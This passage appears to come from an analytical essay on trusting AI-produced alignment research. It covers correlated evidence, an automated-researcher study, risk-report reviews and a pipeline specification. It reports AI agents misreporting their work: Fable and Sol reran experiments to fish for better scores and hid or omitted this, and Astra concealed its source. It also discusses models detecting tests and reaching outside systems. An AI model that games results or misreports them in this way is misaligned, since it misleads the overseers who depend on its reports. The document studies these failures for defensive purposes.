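Agents will make mistakes in these judgements, and human reviewers may be unusually bad at catching them. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognize 80. Training removes 60 of the recognizable errors and 5 of the others. Only 35 errors remain, but reviewers can recognize just 20 of them, or 57% instead of 80%, so a spot check that was adequate before training is now too small.

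Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would hardly ever make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A flawed measure of safety could do more damage than a single bad experiment, because other agents would design their methods to score well on it.

An assessment can be wrong even when every paper in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. The papers may share an assumption or a method, the agents may share training data, and the human reviewers may share biases. If the assessment treats the papers as independent, it will be overconfident.

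Comparing papers two at a time can miss a dependence among them. Suppose paper A is sound exactly when assumption X is true, and paper B exactly when assumption Y is true. Paper C is sound exactly when X and Y are both true or both false. If X and Y are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, learning whether one paper is sound doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. But whether any two papers are sound determines whether the third is.

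In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could go unnoticed until a deployed model causes a catastrophe. Even without a catastrophe, correction may come too late. The few medical reviews that corrected their results after a retraction typically took more than two years to do so, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

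This part of the argument is strongest for future systems that could cause irreversible harm. If an assessment of one of today's models is wrong, developers can still restrict or withdraw the model and learn from the mistake.

### Ten reassuring papers

Bowkis and colleagues use an example to show the danger of combining evidence. Ten papers each suggest that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, and all ten might assume the same theory of how models behave. The example has no figures, but a simple version with numbers shows how much the shared assumption could matter.

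Start with even odds that the model is safe. Suppose that a paper is certain to look reassuring if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is unsafe. Each reassuring paper then favors safety by 2 to 1. If the ten papers are independent, they favor it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the model is unsafe is

1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which is 80% likely to be true. If it is false, the papers would look reassuring anyway, whether or not the model is safe. A safe model would still be certain to produce ten reassuring papers. For an unsafe model, the probability is

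0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2008

and the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.2008 / (1 + 0.2008) ≈ 17%

Ten reassuring papers out of ten are more likely if the tests can't produce any other result, so these results raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%. Multiplying the initial 20% chance that the papers are worthless by the 50% chance that the model is unsafe in that case gives 10%, which is too low because it ignores this update.

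| Number of reassuring papers | Chance the model is unsafe, independent papers | Chance the model is unsafe, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

Because the papers share an assumption, almost all the benefit comes from the first five. An eleventh paper of the same kind would lower the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. A paper that favored safety by 2 to 1 without relying on the assumption would lower the risk to 9%. Testing the assumption could help even more. If the researchers were 99.9% sure of it instead of 80%, the ten existing papers would put the risk at 0.2%.

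The risk depends on how a false assumption would affect the papers' results. If it made them random, ten reassuring papers in a row would be very unlikely, so the risk would be only about 0.12%. The dangerous assumptions are those that, if false, make every test look good. One plausible example is the assumption that the model doesn't detect when people are testing it. If it does, it could behave well in every test.

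### Whether a general discount would help

An obvious reply is that people will give all AI-made research less weight because they know some of it is bad, even if they can't tell which parts. On this view, the main result will be wasted effort, with huge amounts of research that barely change anyone's mind.

The ten-paper case tests this reply. To reach the correct 17% risk, a reader who treats the papers as independent would have to count each one as favoring safety by about 1.17 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. But if the agents write another ten papers that rely on the same assumption, the same discount gives a risk of 3.9%, while the correct figure is still 17%. After 100 papers, it gives about one in nine million. If the original ten papers really are independent, the discount overstates the risk, giving 17% instead of 0.1%.

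A uniform discount per paper is therefore right only for a specific number of papers with a specific pattern of shared error. Agents can produce papers very quickly, so any fixed discount will eventually be too small. A uniform discount also gives researchers no reason to prefer an independent test over another paper of the same kind.

A limit on the total weight of AI-made research would work better. A reader might assume a one-in-five chance that the whole body of research is uninformative, however large it is. That gives the right answer in the ten-paper case because it treats the papers as resting on a single shared assumption. But the reader would need to know that one in five is the right figure, and would still give too little weight to any papers that don't share the flaw. Such a limit may prevent overconfidence, but readers can't learn much from the research until somebody identifies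 what the papers have in common.

### Research with a preset measure of success

Automated research is easier to trust when researchers can agree in advance on how to measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

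Each run begins with a literature review. Four "librarian" agents search the web and build a shared survey of earlier methods, with a recipe for reproducing each one. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey and propose methods of their own. They test each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes. They share their results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

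Before training, an agent has to describe its method in a short paper. The system freezes that paper so the agent can't change its explanation to fit the result. A monitor also checks that the code matches the description and doesn't use test data.

The agents try to improve a model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the system calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score their method has closed, then takes the geometric mean of the results. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 64% of one gap and 25% of the other would score √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

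These benchmarks protect the research from some errors in the literature survey. If a librarian exaggerates how well a method works, the agents may waste time on it, but the method won't improve the scores. In a literature review, the exaggeration could simply be repeated in the conclusion. The benchmarks offer less protection against omissions, since the agents may never try a good method that the survey leaves out.

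For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method improved on the untrained model in another benchmark that the agents had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one model generates conversations to provoke bad behavior in another. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

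For a human baseline, the team recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem, compared with about four for the researchers. Some of the 150 will have scored well by luck. The study is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas.

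### What the benchmarks left open

The methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. The system rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but its test could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if all ten were, and the results were independent, the probability of every score falling would be only 1 in 1,024.

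The ten results aren't independent, because they involve only five models. Methods for the same model share a baseline score, so one baseline that was high by chance could account for several of the drops. Counting each model once gives a probability of 1 in 32, which is still reason to suspect a real loss. Combining weak results can reveal a problem that no single result shows clearly, but the strength of the conclusion depends on how many of them are independent.

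The agents' proposals weren't very independent either. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking, 95% did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. If five agents recommend the same method after reading the same survey, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the survey itself.

Claude models also did most of the checking. They monitored the code, looked for cheating, and acted as both interviewer and judge in the Petri tests. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 ran the search for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). It could easily have missed tricks that the researchers' own monitor had missed, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

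The team tested how much each part of the system mattered to the sycophancy score by removing parts one at a time. The score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review, and from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum where agents shared results. Neither effect is well established, because these are single runs and the two starting scores differ by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute.

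People still had to choose the benchmarks, one of the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. For each candidate, the team inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Even if all 25 labels were correct, as many as 11% of the labels in the full benchmark could be wrong. A benchmark with perfect labels could still measure something other than the behavior that matters after deployment.

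Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research without such measures. A blog post about the same work, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is less cautious. Its title includes "reliably" and omits "well-characterized". The post also describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", while the paper refers to preset benchmarks or evaluations instead of "open-ended human judgment". An AI research assistant that found only the blog post would repeat the stronger claim.

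Another experiment comes close to the plan Bowkis and colleagues criticize. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten known problems, while an overall safety assessment also has to cover problems nobody has thought to measure.

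### How agents describe their own results

When agents write up their own research, their descriptions can mislead even if every sentence is true. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips.

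After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance at all. But both models reported better results than they had achieved, because they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their notes show that they knew this was misleading. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

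Repeating a useless experiment can produce a convincing result. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. A reader who sees only the best run can't distinguish this from a real improvement. Repeated runs were also the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's study, making up 26 of the 39 cases. Models from competing companies therefore make the same kind of misleading claim, and an assessment that combined their papers would count the same bias several times.

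The write-ups also obscured where the ideas came from. Sol's and Fable's barely mentioned the earlier methods they had built on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human paper in training. It based its method on a partial version of the paper's technique and searched the code for the technique's name, but its write-up never mentioned the technique. A reviewer who compared Astra's report with the original paper might have counted them as two separate discoveries. Owen and Bye found the connection from the model's activity, so an automatic log is a better record of sources than the agent's own account.

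Even when agents can do the technical work, their conclusions may not satisfy experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to give a failure rate, though these researchers were in a good position to judge.

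Automated reviewers cannot yet replace such experts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tests AI-written papers with an automated reviewer and concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation". The study's other reviewers, who examine the code and other material behind each paper, identify three types of failure.

### An outside check on a real assessment

Anthropic publishes overall safety assessments of its own models, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

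The part on misalignment sets out eight claims. One is that severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The training that Anthropic actually used is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
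- Tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is "unlikely".

As in the ten-paper case, concluding "very unlikely" from these four judgements requires an assumption about how independent they are. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, the results for both earlier and current models could be too reassuring. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but Claude belongs to the model family that the report assesses.

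METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

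METR and Anthropic therefore agree on the conclusion but not on which claim is critical. The difference will matter when a more capable model is developed, because an assessment based on limited abilities would no longer apply, while one based on good alignment might.

METR's agreement also adds no separate evidence, because its reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't discover evidence the report had left out, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR reports that there were no redactions and that no conclusion changed before publication.

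Readers outside both organizations can check even less. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had wider access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR responded sensibly by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the public evidence ends.

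So far, outside reviewers have found errors and weak arguments in time to revise the next assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's August report rated that risk as low. METR agreed, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety filters that the company had previously missed.

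A request from METR also helped expose a serious omission in one of Anthropic's searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had reached the real internet during security tests and broken into outside systems. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

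The transcripts relevant to the fourth incident weren't in the original set, so checking more of that set would not have revealed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, though it would have missed any that neither the software nor Claude could recognize.

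### Compressing a body of research

If agents produce thousands of papers, people won't be able to read them all. An agent could choose the most important ones, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest future research on an alternative they call compactification, in which an agent would write a few new research outputs designed to capture everything learned from the larger collection. People could then study those outputs closely.

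To score the result, a separate agent would read only the new outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would indicate better compression. Developers could also use this score in training to make agents better at compressing research.

The score measures agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right. Suppose a collection contains 100 conclusions and ten are wrong. A compressed version that leads the second agent to all 100 gets a perfect score, while one that corrects the ten errors gets 90. Training on this score would therefore discourage agents from correcting mistakes. The same applies to a new experiment that contradicts the old papers, even if the new result is right.

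An agent could avoid the penalty by reporting both the original conclusion and the reason it is wrong. But the explanation would take up space without improving the score, so training gives the agent no reason to include it.

The method might still help reveal shared assumptions. If ten papers reach the same conclusion because they rely on one theory, stating that theory is an efficient way to let a reader predict all ten, so the compressed version could expose an assumption that was hard to spot in the separate papers. However, if the second agent already takes the theory for granted, it can predict the conclusions without being told the theory. This is especially likely if the agent is a model trained on similar data, and the compressed version might then leave out the assumption that people most need to see.

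Compression also doesn't make evidence more independent. Bowkis and colleagues hope that fewer outputs will make correlations easier to handle, and the correlations should be easier to examine. But if an agent compresses the ten reassuring papers into one, the risk is still 17%.

A better test would be to plant errors in collections of papers and measure whether people find more of them with the compressed version than by spending the same time on the original papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. The score could also include predictions of new experiments, so that an agent would benefit from correcting a false conclusion. A predictor from a different developer would help only if its errors were measurably different.

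### A specification for a pipeline

The requirements below are for a pipeline in which AI agents read and produce research that people use to judge whether a model is safe. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the practice or something very close to it, though not necessarily in safety research. "Borrowed" means another field relies on the practice. "Untested" means the case for it rests on argument, arithmetic or a single example.

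| Area | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Copy reference details from a database, and record the version and the date of the last retraction check. | Tested: database lookups raised the share of fully correct references from 51% to 78%. |
| Provenance | Save the passage behind each claim, and use software to confirm that it is in the source. | Tested: in the Spanish plume study, this exposed seven faulty quotations among about 300. |
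| Provenance | Link each claim to the claims and data it depends on, and mark any evidence that outsiders can't see. | Borrowed from formal mathematics, except for the marking of hidden evidence, which METR has begun to do. |
| Provenance | Fix the description of each experiment before it starts, and log every run automatically. | Borrowed from systematic reviews, which fix their protocols in advance. Chen and colleagues do this but didn't measure how much it helps. |
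| Spot checks | Have two people separately compare every critical claim with the original evidence. | Borrowed from systematic reviews, where double-checking still misses many errors. |
| Spot checks | Check at least 150 of the other claims, drawn at random one by one. | Borrowed from statistics. With perfect checkers, 150 clean results rule out error rates above about 2%. |
| Spot checks | Plant known errors to measure how many the checkers catch, and repeat this whenever the agents change. | Untested |
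| Spot checks | Let an outside organization choose some of the material to examine. | Untested, though a request from METR led Anthropic to transcripts its own search had missed. |
| Independence | List the assumptions behind each result, and group the results that share one. | Borrowed from safety engineering, which maps such links with networks of probabilities. |
| Independence | Recalculate the conclusion as if each shared assumption were false. | Borrowed from meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time. |
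| Independence | Measure how often the models used as authors, checkers and judges make the same mistakes. | Tested on multiple-choice questions, forecasts and comparisons of answers. |
| Independence | Choose methods with one set of tests and report results from another that the agents never see. | Tested by Chen and colleagues on ten known problems. |
| Independence | Use compressed research as a guide to the original papers, not as a replacement. | Untested |
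| Independence | State in advance what would reopen the assessment, such as a model gaining an ability that a critical claim rules out. | Untested |

The tested requirements mostly concern references, quotations and benchmarks. There is much less evidence for the requirements that matter most in the ten-paper case, which involve finding shared assumptions and deciding how likely they are to fail. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine forecasts of related events correctly. That would be a good place to start, because researchers can wait for the events and check the answers.

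The specification also needs rules for what to do when a check fails. If a critical claim turns out to be wrong, the team should withdraw the conclusion until they have recalculated it. If the random sample contains an error, the team should recheck every claim that came from the same model, prompt or source. If the checkers miss many of the planted errors, the team will need a larger sample or a different kind of checker.

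The assessment of the ten papers should give three figures: a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe if the shared assumption is true, a 50% chance if it is false, and a 17% chance overall. It should also name the assumption and explain why the researchers think it is 80% likely. A developer who sees only the 17% might ask for more papers rather than a test of the assumption.
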